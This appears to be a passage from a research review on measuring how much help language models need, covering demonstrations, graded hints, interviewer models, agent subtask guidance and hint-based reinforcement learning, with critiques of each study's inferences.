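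Repeated failure is more informative than a single failure. If a model fails eight independent attempts, its true success rate is probably below about 31%, since a model with a higher rate would fail all eight less than 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues found one such case that is hard to attribute to chance, in which a model solved both tested steps in all eight attempts but failed the whole problem eight times, even when given both answers.

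Likewise, one correct answer to a sub-question doesn't prove that a model reliably knows the fact, as Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Composition Collapse*. To test whether a model can tell which came first, the telephone or flight, they first ask for each date in several wordings. They count a wrong final answer as a failed combination only if the model gave the right date every time and also answered each sub-question correctly. On their 390 questions about dates and the order of events, checking only the sub-questions would have overstated the rate of failed combinations by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

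With both checks in place, three models that recalled the facts about equally well differed widely on the simplest two-fact questions. Qwen3-8B failed none, Qwen2.5-7B failed 12% and DeepHermes-3 failed 47%. Only 17 to 25 questions per model passed the checks, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap as wide as that between Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes-3 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Yu and colleagues then let the models write out their reasoning before answering. This corrected 70–75% of the failures that had passed both checks. In most of these cases, the models had the facts but needed to write out the steps to combine them.

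## Demonstrations, hints and interviewers as other forms of help

Letting a model write out its reasoning is about the least help a tester can give, because it adds no information about the question, while STaD's solved steps add a great deal. Other researchers have given models worked examples, hints, comments on a failed attempt, or a person who steps in when the model goes wrong. Each kind of help removes a different obstacle, so success with it suggests a different weakness.

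| Help | What the model receives | What researchers measure | Weakness it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Other questions with their solutions | Which questions become solvable | Not seeing what kind of solution or answer a question needs |
| Graded hints | More and more of this question's solution | Accuracy at each number of hints | Trouble starting or continuing a long solution |
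| An interviewer | Comments on the model's own attempt | Requirements met before and after | Trouble repairing a faulty attempt |
| Guiding questions | Smaller questions that lead through the task | Success on the last one, and the share answered | Not finding the intermediate goals |
| Prepared starting points | A task with its earlier stages completed | Success rate at each stage | A stage the model cannot complete |
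| Human intervention | Whatever a person decides to give | Number, length or type of interventions | Getting stuck without noticing |

### Demonstrations and three zones

A demonstration is a different question, printed with its solution before the one the model has to answer. Models often do better after a few demonstrations even though their weights stay the same, an effect known as in-context learning. Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, treat demonstrations as scaffolding and sort each model's questions into three zones:

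- **Solved alone:** the model answers correctly without demonstrations.
- **Solved only with demonstrations:** the model fails alone and succeeds after seeing them. Cui and Sachan call this zone the model's ZPD.
- **Unsolved:** the model fails either way.

In symbols, the middle zone is {*x* : *F*(*y*(∅)) < τ and *F*(*y*(*c*)) > τ}. Here *y*(∅) is the model's answer to question *x* without help, *y*(*c*) is its answer after the demonstrations *c*, *F* scores an answer, and τ is the threshold for an acceptable score.

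The definition depends on *c*, since a model may fail after one set of demonstrations and succeed after another. Nobody can try them all. There are about 186 billion ways to choose eight demonstrations from only 100 candidates, even if their order doesn't matter. Cui and Sachan therefore search in three steps:

1. They collect candidates that resemble the question or its correct answer, in wording or in meaning, and add some random ones from the less similar half of the pool.
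2. They place each candidate before the question, calculate how probable the correct answer becomes, and keep the best one.
3. They leave that demonstration in place, look for the best second one, and continue until they have eight.

This greedy search can miss two demonstrations that help only when used together, so some questions in the unsolved zone would move to the middle zone with better demonstrations. Cui and Sachan therefore call their measured ZPD a lower bound.

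It is a lower bound on how many questions some set of demonstrations could fix. But it may overstate how many the model can learn to solve from examples, because the search uses the correct answer and may find demonstrations that favour that answer for a bad reason. This is most likely on EZStance, the second of their two datasets, where the model decides whether a text is for, against or neutral towards something. Eight examples labelled "against" could push a model towards "against" whatever the text says. Putting the same eight before a text with a different label would test this.

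GSM8K answers are harder to influence in this way, but another explanation applies. The unaided prompt contains little more than the problem and the word "Answer", whereas the demonstrations contain step-by-step solutions. Four of the eight Llama models that Cui and Sachan tested had no instruction tuning, and some may have needed only a reminder to write out their steps. Giving the models eight unrelated problems, solved in the same format, would show how much of the middle zone this explains.

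### Overlap between models

To see whether different models have different zones, Cui and Sachan divided the number of questions that two models' zones share by the size of the smaller zone. On GSM8K, this overlap averaged 0.84 across all pairs of models for questions solved alone, 0.58 for the middle zone and 0.42 for unsolved questions. For some pairs, the overlap in the middle zone was as low as 0.21. They conclude that each model has its own ZPD.

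These averages also need a baseline. If two zones were unrelated, their expected overlap would equal the larger zone's share of all questions. For example, if a model solves 80% of GSM8K alone, that zone would have an overlap of about 0.8 with any smaller, unrelated zone. An overlap of 0.84 could therefore be close to chance for such a model, while 0.42 could be far above chance for a pair with small unsolved zones.

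Differences in overall ability also make the models' middle zones differ. The models range from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and a large model solves alone many questions that a small model solves only with demonstrations. Those questions are not in the large model's middle zone, even if the same things are difficult for both models. Comparing only models with similar unaided scores would be closer to Vygotsky's comparison of two children who tested at the same level alone and differed only with help.

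### Demonstrations that hurt

In real use, the correct answer isn't available to guide the choice of demonstrations, so Cui and Sachan also tested KATE, an existing method that picks the examples most similar to the question. With KATE's demonstrations, some models got questions wrong that they had solved alone. This happened on up to 14% of the questions in GSM8K and 18% in EZStance, depending on the model. Llama 3 70B lost more correct answers than it gained.

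None of the three zones covers questions that a model answers correctly alone but gets wrong with help. Cui and Sachan count them as solved alone, which makes sense for a study of ideal help. STaD can't detect harm from help either, because it stops testing a question once the model answers it correctly unaided. Giving help on solved questions too would require more runs, but it would show how often the rewriting itself confuses a model.

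### An item response model

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods from educational testing that estimate a learner's ability and a question's difficulty together. Cui and Sachan extend it with a term for help:

P(correct) = σ(θ·α − *d* + *g* θᶜ·αᶜ)

The product θ·α is large when the model's skills match those the question requires, and *d* is the question's difficulty. The term θᶜ·αᶜ is the gain from demonstrations, and *g* is 1 if the model gets them and 0 if it doesn't. The function σ turns the total into a probability.

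Suppose the match is 1, the difficulty is 2 and the gain from demonstrations is 3. Without demonstrations, the total is −1, which gives a 27% chance of a correct answer. With them, the total is 2 and the chance is 88%, so the question probably belongs in the middle zone. Cui and Sachan calculate the question's part of the formula from its text, so they can predict the zone of a new question. They calculate the model's part from its past answers, so they have to test a new model before they can make predictions for it.

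The formula's score is how often it gave a higher probability to a correct answer than to a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. For GSM8K answers with demonstrations, the formula scored 0.82, but a version fitted only to unaided answers, with no term for help, already scored 0.77. On EZStance, the full formula scored 0.66 and the version without the help term scored 0.61.

Köhler's co-worker, who thought that assisted results followed from unaided ones, was therefore partly right about these models. The unaided answers provide most of the information that the formula uses, and testing with help adds a little more. On GSM8K, demonstrations tended to help slightly more on questions that were easier for a model, while on EZStance they helped more on harder ones. We would expect the EZStance pattern if the chosen demonstrations simply pushed models towards the correct label.

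The formula can also be used to decide when to add demonstrations. On GSM8K, adding them only where it predicted a benefit matched or beat adding them everywhere for six of the eight models, while giving the models less text to process.

### Three hints from a reference solution

Demonstrations leave all the work on the question itself to the model. Graded hints, such as the prepared series that Campione and Brown used with children, do some of that work for it. *Graders should cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about improving automatic marking by showing the marker a reference solution. Zhou, Arnold and colleagues also use the reference solutions to make hard problems easier. They have Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn each solution into three partial solutions, each extending the one before, without revealing the final answer.

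Their example is to find every angle *x* from 0° up to 180° at which sin 6*x* + cos 4*x* = 0. A first hint might rewrite cos 4*x* as sin(90° − 4*x*). A second could factor the sum as 2 sin(*x* + 45°) cos(5*x* − 45°), and a third could state that either *x* = 135° or 5*x* − 45° is one of 90°, 270°, 450°, 630° and 810°. With all three hints, the model only has to solve five short equations, which give 27°, 63°, 99°, 135° and 171°, so success would show very little about its ability in trigonometry.

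Zhou, Arnold and colleagues ran this test on problems from MATH, a collection of school and competition mathematics, and sampled eight answers per problem. Accuracy rose from almost 0% without hints to 80% with all three. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro had similar scores with no hints and with three, but their scores differed more with one or two, so a moderate amount of help was the most informative for comparing them.

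The starting score is almost 0% because Zhou, Arnold and colleagues kept only problems that both Gemini models solved less than 10% of the time. This also affects the comparison with other models. GPT-4o did at least as well as Gemini Pro without hints, but nobody had removed the problems that GPT-4o could solve.

The selection can't so easily explain why GPT-4o gained less from each hint, or why Flash eventually overtook it by more than 30 points. Zhou, Arnold and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is better on hard problems and the Gemini models are better at using hints. Another test supports the conclusion about hints. On 148 olympiad-level problems, a judge compared each model's solutions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. GPT-4o won 40.2% of its comparisons without hints and only 26.6% with three, while Flash rose from 42.2% to 47.0%. Claude was also the judge, which may have lowered every other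 model's score, but that doesn't explain why GPT-4o's win rate fell while Flash's rose.

A model can fail with hints because it can't do the remaining steps or because it doesn't build on someone else's work. GPT-4o may have ignored the partial solution and started over with its own approach. STaD's rewriting could help distinguish these causes, because it replaces the original problem with a shorter one. If GPT-4o could solve the five equations as a separate question but failed when they appeared at the end of a hint, its weakness would be in using hints. Zhou, Arnold and colleagues found the same trend with other hint writers, but only for the two Gemini models, so GPT-4o could still have a specific problem with Claude's way of writing.

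### Hints for current models

Hints still matter for much newer models. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) uses puzzles that people wrote for one another, some with hints from the person who posted them. On 40 puzzles with hints, removing the hints lowered the accuracy of GPT-6.1 Sol by 10.5 points and that of Claude Opus 5.5 by 15 points. Most of the loss came from puzzles with two or more hints, where accuracy fell by 23.5 and 26.3 points, respectively. On puzzles with a single hint, accuracy changed by at most 4.8 points.

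The researchers also reran the 215 puzzles that never had hints, using the same text. Total accuracy changed by no more than 1.4 points, but 9 to 13 puzzles went from right to wrong and a similar number from wrong to right. At that rate, chance would flip about two of the 40 hinted puzzles in each direction. The net losses of roughly four and six puzzles are larger than that, though not by much for GPT-6.1 Sol.

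The reruns also show that a model's average can stay almost the same while its result changes on about one puzzle in ten. This could make k unreliable in STaD, because k depends on single results.

### An interviewer who has seen the solution

The help described so far is the same whatever the model gets wrong. *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, 2025) instead has one model interview another about its mistakes. The interviewer is given a reference solution, the other model's program and any error messages. It gives a hint, and the interviewee writes a new version. This repeats until the interviewer accepts the program or they reach a fixed number of rounds.

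The 55 tasks come from DevAI, a benchmark of data science and machine learning projects. Each task has a list of requirements and a graph of which ones depend on others. In one task, a program has to load a set of tweets, clean them, convert the words into vectors, train a classifier to detect sentiment, and save its accuracy. The score is the share of requirements a program meets, but a requirement counts only if the program also meets its prerequisites. A program that loads the wrong tweets therefore also loses credit for cleaning, conversion and training, even if its code for those steps is correct.

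With GPT-4.1-mini as the interviewer, Rontogiannis and colleagues report these average scores:

| Interviewee | Before hints | After hints | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35.45% | 6.64% | −28.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.83% | 53.96% | +7.13 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.02% | 45.55% | −9.47 |
| o3-mini | 55.76% | 56.68% | +0.92 |
| o4-mini | 50.55% | 58.89% | +8.34 |

The paper concludes that single-turn benchmarks "severely underestimate" what models can do. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the largest gain is about eight points and two of the five models did worse after a conversation with an interviewer who knew the solution.

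All the models improved most on requirements about datasets and the computing environment. Rontogiannis and colleagues told the interviewer always to provide the code that downloads the dataset, so the models may have failed without help more because they didn't know where to find the dataset than because they lacked a skill. Because of the dependency graph, that code alone could earn credit for four requirements in the tweet task.

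The interviewee had to print its whole program again in every round, and only the last version counted. Rontogiannis and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo lost track of earlier corrections and often failed to reproduce the complete program. If so, its 29-point drop reflects difficulty copying long code. Scoring the best version from each conversation would separate that problem from an inability to repair mistakes.

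The interviewer may also have caused some of the damage. Two of the sample hints only confirm that the program meets every requirement. The interviewer should have ended the conversation there, and continuing may have led the model to rewrite a program that already worked. The conversation itself may be another cause, since Laban and Hayashi found that models do worse when instructions arrive over several turns. A control group of models that were only asked to revise, without a hint, would show how much damage comes from rewriting alone.

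Experts rated 100 of GPT-4.1-mini's hints, 20 for each interviewee, on whether they removed an obstacle without giving away more than necessary, and the average was 4.32 out of 5. Hints from a weaker interviewer, GPT-4o-mini, averaged 3.48, and most models gained little from them. But GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.1-mini got worse even with the higher-rated hints, so a hint that looks good to an expert may not help the model that receives it.

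This interviewer resembles Wood's tutor, who adjusts each move to the learner. It starts with small hints, becomes more explicit if the mistake remains, and finally quotes code from the reference solution. The final score doesn't count the hints, so two models with the same score may have had very different amounts of help. Recording the number of rounds and the most explicit hint each model needed would make the results comparable in the way Campione and Brown's were.

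An earlier design, *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (2024), also lets the interviewer modify the original question and ask follow-up questions. A follow-up could show whether a model that corrected its answer understood the correction, which a before-and-after score can't show.

### Counting help in agent tests

Tests of agents, which act through software tools over many steps, need a way to give partial credit because an agent can work for a long time and still fail. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, used 40 security competition tasks in which the agent has to find a hidden string called a flag. They report three scores:

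- **Unguided performance:** whether the agent finds the flag without help.
- **Subtask-guided performance:** whether it finds the flag after a series of smaller questions.
- **Subtask performance:** the share of those questions, including the last one about the flag, that it answers correctly.

In one task, the smaller questions ask which file contains the login details, which file contains a security flaw, which operator in that file causes the flaw, and what type of value exploits it. GPT-4o got only the second question wrong and found the flag, so its subtask performance was 4/5 and its subtask-guided performance was 1. The third question named the file that GPT-4o had failed to identify in the second, so the questions supplied information as well as intermediate goals.

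Guidance raised GPT-4o's success rate from 12.5% to 17.5% but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 17.5% to 15%. Each agent had one attempt, and one task is worth 2.5 points, so Claude solved just one fewer task with guidance. The limits on actions also differed, since an unguided agent had 15 rounds for the whole task and a guided one had five for each question. Five might be too few for the last and hardest step.

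*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes another way of counting help, which Phuong and colleagues used in 2024. They divided each task into milestones and started the agent ten times at each one, with the earlier work already done. From the results, they estimated an upper limit on the agent's chance of completing the whole task. In a task with four milestones, two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at every milestone, which put the limit below one in 2,700.

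This method tests each stage separately, so a failure at the first milestone doesn't hide what the agent can do at the third. But as with STaD's isolated tests, a prepared starting point may not resemble the state the agent would reach by itself. Højmark and colleagues, cited in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, found that milestone estimates can be lower than the success rate on whole tasks.

More recent studies count what people do when an agent has trouble. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) divides the number of human steps by the number of agent steps. It also records how often the agent takes at least one more action after a person intervenes, which distinguishes correcting the agent from finishing the task for it.

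*Atria Dawn* (2026) classifies help by type. In the study, people who had worked with agents recalled the most serious difficulty in each task. Human intervention moved the work forward in 76% of the 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty and response. People mostly added context or clarified what they wanted (35.2%), or diagnosed the problem or changed the method (34.7%). They edited part of the work in only 3.2% of cases and took over in 0.7%. OpenAI's figures, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, cover whether people had to intervene at all. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention.

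The types of help an agent needs are more useful for diagnosis than the totals. An agent that needs someone to find its mistake has a weakness, but one that needs clearer requirements may not, since a human colleague would need them too.

*ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of agents in professional software, records both the number of interventions and the seconds a person spends on them. Time is the better measure when an intervention can range from a click to a long repair. When people could take over whenever they chose, Qwen2.5-VL's success rate on one group of tasks in a code editor rose from 6.7% to 66.7%. The agents gained much less when they had to ask for help, mainly because they seldom asked.

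## Whether a task solved with help is one the model can learn

An and colleagues call a question learnable if the target model fails it alone but answers it correctly once some of its steps are solved. They also advise developers to generate training data for whole skill combinations instead of individual skills, and to train models specifically to coordinate skills. They don't train any models themselves, so both the label and the advice are predictions.

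The label rests on the doubtful inference that a target can learn a task if it can solve it with help. Suppose a target solves the question about flipping a house only when told that Josh spent $130,000 in total and that the house is now worth $200,000. This shows that it can subtract one number from the other. To solve the original question, it would have to learn to add up the spending and work out the new value, which the teacher model did for it. Its success with help is mainly evidence that it can do the subtraction, which it doesn't need to learn.

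Success with help could still be a sign that the model can learn the task, since a model that lacks one step may need less training than one that lacks four. To find out, researchers would have to train the model and then test it without help, preferably on new questions so that it can't rely on memorized answers. They would also have to train it on intractable questions, because it might improve just as much on those.

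### What assisted tests predict about children

Educational psychologists have argued about a similar inference. Many teachers and researchers take a child's zone of proximal development to include any task the child can do with help. Chaiklin (2003), in *The Zone of Proximal Development in Vygotsky's Analysis of Learning and Instruction*, objects that Vygotsky's concept is narrower and concerns how instruction relates to a child's development. On this reading, the zone consists of mental functions that are maturing as the child moves towards the next period of childhood. Success with help on a task matters only as evidence about those functions, and a child can learn long division without those functions maturing.

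In this sense, a language model with fixed weights has no ZPD. But An and colleagues need only the weaker claim that performance with help predicts what a learner will later do alone. Researchers have tested this claim on children through dynamic assessment.

Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs reviewed 24 such studies in 2008. Assisted scores predicted later achievement better when every child got the same help than when the tester adapted it to the child's answers. They also predicted results on tests of specific material better than they predicted results on broad standardized tests or teachers' judgements. The first finding supports using a fixed series of hints, like STaD's, rather than a tutor who adapts the help.

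A high correlation with later achievement isn't enough to justify an assisted test, because unaided scores predict achievement too. Suppose that assisted and unaided scores each correlate at 0.6 with later achievement and at 0.8 with each other. The unaided score alone then explains 36% of the variation in achievement (0.6²), and both together explain 40%. The assisted test adds only four percentage points, although it takes much longer to give.

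The added value is often modest in practice as well. *Examining the Predictive Validity of a Dynamic Assessment of Decoding* followed 134 first-graders who had made too little progress in reading through 14 weeks of small-group tutoring. The assisted test explained 3–13% of the variation in their response to the tutoring beyond what other measures explained, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17 to 0.36.

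Fuchs, Compton and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamic Assessment of Algebraic Learning in Predicting Third Graders' Development*, measured how readily 122 children learned algebra with help. The children then had 16 weeks of lessons on word problems, either their usual ones or an improved programme. On problems similar to those in the lessons, the type of lesson was enough to account for the results. The score from the assisted algebra assessment helped predict results only on less familiar problems.

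In both studies, the researchers taught the children after the assessment and then measured what they had learned. A child may also learn during a dynamic assessment, so the score can reflect some learning. STaD's target model does not learn from one variation to the next, so its minimum scaffolding level (k) does not reflect learning. The closest equivalent of dynamic assessment for a model would be a short training run on some questions, followed by an unaided test on others.

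### Training on questions that demonstrations can fix

Cui and Sachan fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K for five passes through the training questions and recorded the loss for each question. Loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct solution, so it falls as the model learns. The average loss was lowest for questions the model had already solved alone, higher for those it had solved only with demonstrations, and highest for those it hadn't solved either way.

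Cui and Sachan conclude that questions which are easier to learn from demonstrations are also easier to learn through training. This is plausible, but average loss over the whole training run reflects both how hard a question was at the start and how much the model learned. If one question's loss falls from 1.0 to 0.2 and another's falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the first has the higher average even though the model learned more from it. Some agreement between the two measures was also likely because Cui and Sachan chose the demonstrations that made the correct solution most probable, and loss also measures that probability. The fall in loss for each group would be more informative, and unaided accuracy on new questions of each kind would be better still.

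They also used the zones to decide the order of training. Their item response formula predicts how much demonstrations will raise the model's chance of answering each question correctly, and the curriculum ranks questions by that gain. A question that goes from 27% to 88% comes early. One that goes from 90% to 95% comes late because the model can nearly always solve it without help, and so does one that goes from 2% to 5%, because even demonstrations barely help. Training begins with the top-ranked group and adds the others one at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

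On both GSM8K and EZStance, this order usually led to faster learning and better results than a random order with the same schedule. But the results come from a single model, and the comparison doesn't show that testing with help was necessary. Demonstrations helped slightly more on easier GSM8K questions, so the curriculum may have worked there partly by putting easier questions first. Ordering questions only by the model's predicted chance of solving them without help would test this.

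### Two training runs with similar scores

Many developers now train reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Wang and colleagues tracked two such training runs with OracleLadder, their test of how much help a model needs. The model tries each problem without help, then with a list of intermediate goals (a roadmap), and then with the roadmap and the answers to those goals. It gets eight attempts at each level and passes the level if at least one succeeds.

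Both runs started from Qwen3-8B-Base and used the same pool of 2,000 mathematics problems. One rewarded only correct final answers, while the other also rewarded correct answers to intermediate goals. The test used 354 different problems.

| | Before training | Reward for final answers | Reward for intermediate goals too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 hard MATH problems | 45.4% | 65.4% | 63.4% |
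| Solved alone | 76 | 106 | 96 |
| Solved only with the roadmap | 50 | 50 | 47 |
| Solved only with the roadmap and answers | 26 | 14 | 22 |
| Never solved | 202 | 184 | 189 |

The MATH scores are close, but the model solved 30 more problems without help after the first run and 20 more after the second. The first run also left fewer problems that needed the intermediate answers.

These differences can't be attributed to the reward, because the second run also began with extra training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had half as many attempts to learn from, and selected its training problems differently. Wang and colleagues therefore don't use the comparison to rank the two methods. The results also fluctuated during training. In the first run, the number of problems solved at any level of help rose from 129 at step 150 to 170 at step 180, when training ended, so a difference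 of ten problems at one checkpoint may not last.

In the first run in the table, the number of problems never solved fell by 18 after training without hints, so at least 18 problems that the untrained model couldn't solve even with help became solvable at some level. A few of these may reflect luck, even with eight attempts per level. Still, it seems that training can make a problem solvable even if the model first failed it with help. The totals don't show whether problems that the untrained model solved with help were more likely to become solvable alone. Finding out would require following each starting group separately and counting how many of its problems the trained model solves without help.

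### Hints that disappear during training

Reinforcement learning has trouble with exactly the problems that interest a tester, the ones a model always fails. A common method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *r* is the attempt's reward (1 if correct and 0 if not), and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If four of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training reinforces the successful attempts. If all 16 fail, every attempt gets zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

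Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaf-GRPO*, use hints to obtain at least one success:

1. For the first 15% of training, the model gets no hints. This reveals which problems it can learn to solve with ordinary practice.
2. Later, if every attempt at a problem fails, the model gets a hint and tries again. The first hints name a useful concept, the next outline a plan, and the last give a concrete calculation. The hints stop as soon as the model succeeds.
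3. The successful attempt replaces one of the failures, so the rewards in the group now differ and the model can learn from them.
4. When the model starts to solve the problem alone, it no longer gets hints for it.

This is much closer than STaD to scaffolding in the educational sense, because the help fades as the learner improves. The first step also suggests a caution for STaD, because a k above 0 doesn't show whether a model needs guidance on a question or only more practice. Some questions that a model fails unaided need only practice, perhaps because the model isn't used to the answer format.

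Zhang, Wu and colleagues then tested the models without hints on seven mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 27.5% before training, 45.2% after ordinary GRPO and 50.9% after Scaf-GRPO. All five models they trained averaged higher scores after training with hints than after ordinary GRPO, by 2.7 to 5.7 percentage points. The most striking single result, a rise from 30.0% to 43.3% on AIME 2024, amounts to four more problems out of 30.

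### Learning to use the hint instead of solving the problem

Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, identify a risk in this approach. Scaf-GRPO makes a successful answer more likely when the prompt contains both the problem and the hint, but in real use the prompt contains only the problem.

In one toy example, a model can choose between two methods. One is a shortcut that always works with a hint and never without it. The other is a sound method that works, say, 60% of the time with or without the hint. Training with the hint favours the shortcut, and the model ends up unable to solve the problem alone. Its success rate with help can therefore rise while its success rate without help falls.

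Their own method, OC-GRPO, corrects for this by giving each hinted answer a weight:

weight = P(answer | problem) / P(answer | problem and hint)

A successful answer keeps most of its credit if the model could easily have written it without the hint, and very little if it depends on the hint. In the simplified version that Agrawal and colleagues analyse, the average weight is *p*/*q* for successes and (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) for failures, where *p* is the success rate without the hint and *q* is the rate with it. If a hint raises the success rate from 1% to 50%, successes get an average weight of 0.02 and failures 1.98. The model then learns mostly to avoid the mistakes it makes despite the hint.

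Zhang, Wu and colleagues deliberately avoid this ratio and report that it made training unstable. Agrawal and colleagues trained with it successfully, and their training collapsed only when they left it out and treated hinted answers as unaided ones. Hint length may explain part of the disagreement. Agrawal and colleagues use the shortest hint that works, and by their analysis the weights can vary more when hints are longer.

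To find that hint, they took 5,586 of the harder MATH problems and kept the 595 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all of 64 attempts. They showed the model the first 20% of a written solution and let it try eight times. If it failed every time, they showed it 40%, then 60%, 80% and finally the whole solution. The amount it needed is much like k, but measured in fifths of a solution and with eight attempts instead of one. The model then went through the original problems and their hinted versions four times.

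The table shows the results without hints. POPE is an earlier method that also provides the beginning of a solution but makes no correction. The new problems come from three other mathematics datasets, and the figures are averages across them.

| | Hard training problems: average attempt | Hard training problems: solved in 16 attempts | New problems: average attempt | New problems: solved in 16 attempts |
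|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.7% | 4.7% | 26.8% | 49.0% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 1.0% | 7.0% | 27.8% | 49.6% |
| POPE | 6.8% | 13.2% | 30.3% | 51.4% |
| OC-GRPO | 6.2% | 14.8% | 31.7% | 51.4% |

Hints clearly helped the model learn to solve some of the problems it couldn't learn from otherwise. But after training on these problems, it still failed all 16 attempts on about 85% of them. It must have been able to solve many of these when shown enough of the solution, so success with help was a poor guide to what this amount of training could teach. Longer training might achieve more, since Agrawal and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights.

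Breaking down the results by hint length would be the best available test of the learnability claim. If problems that needed 20% of the solution as a hint became solvable without help much more often than those that needed 80%, the amount of help would be a useful predictor of what the model can learn, even though most problems remained unsolved.

On new problems, OC-GRPO scored 31.7% and ordinary GRPO scored 27.8%, but ordinary GRPO was trained only on the 595 problems that the model had always failed, so it had almost nothing to learn from. A developer without hints would also train on the other 4,991 problems, which would be a stronger baseline. On OmniMath, one of the three new sets, OC-GRPO raised the success rate of an average attempt from 22.0% to 24.3%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 45.9% to 44.3%. There, the model mostly became more reliable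 on problems it could already solve sometimes.

Results from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, show why the final test should use new questions. After training with POPE, the model solved its hard training problems in 6.1% of attempts, compared with 1.3% after OC-GRPO. On new problems, OC-GRPO did slightly better, with 25.2% against 24.0% for POPE. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small difference on new problems could be chance. But evidently a method can be much better at teaching the diagnosed problems without being better at teaching the skills behind them.

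### Training on skill combinations

These training studies choose whole problems, whereas An and colleagues recommend choosing data by skill combination. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, a small model failed almost every pair of skills it had mastered separately, which supports the idea that practising skills one at a time isn't enough. But that result doesn't show that a diagnosis like STaD's would find the right combinations to practise.

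Granite 2B would be a good model for such a test because it often needed help with unit conversion followed by duration arithmetic. Researchers could train one copy on new questions that combine the two skills, a second on separate questions for each skill, and a third on a random selection of ToT questions. All three training sets should contain the same total number of reasoning steps, or the first copy might improve simply because its questions are longer. The researchers would then test all three copies on new questions without help.

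If the first copy did better than the second on questions that combine the skills, that result would support training on combinations. If it also did better than the third, the diagnosis would have helped in choosing the data. To test the label "learnable", the researchers would repeat the experiment with a combination that the model usually fails even with help. If practice improved the model's performance equally on both combinations, the distinction between learnable and intractable questions would not help in deciding what to train.
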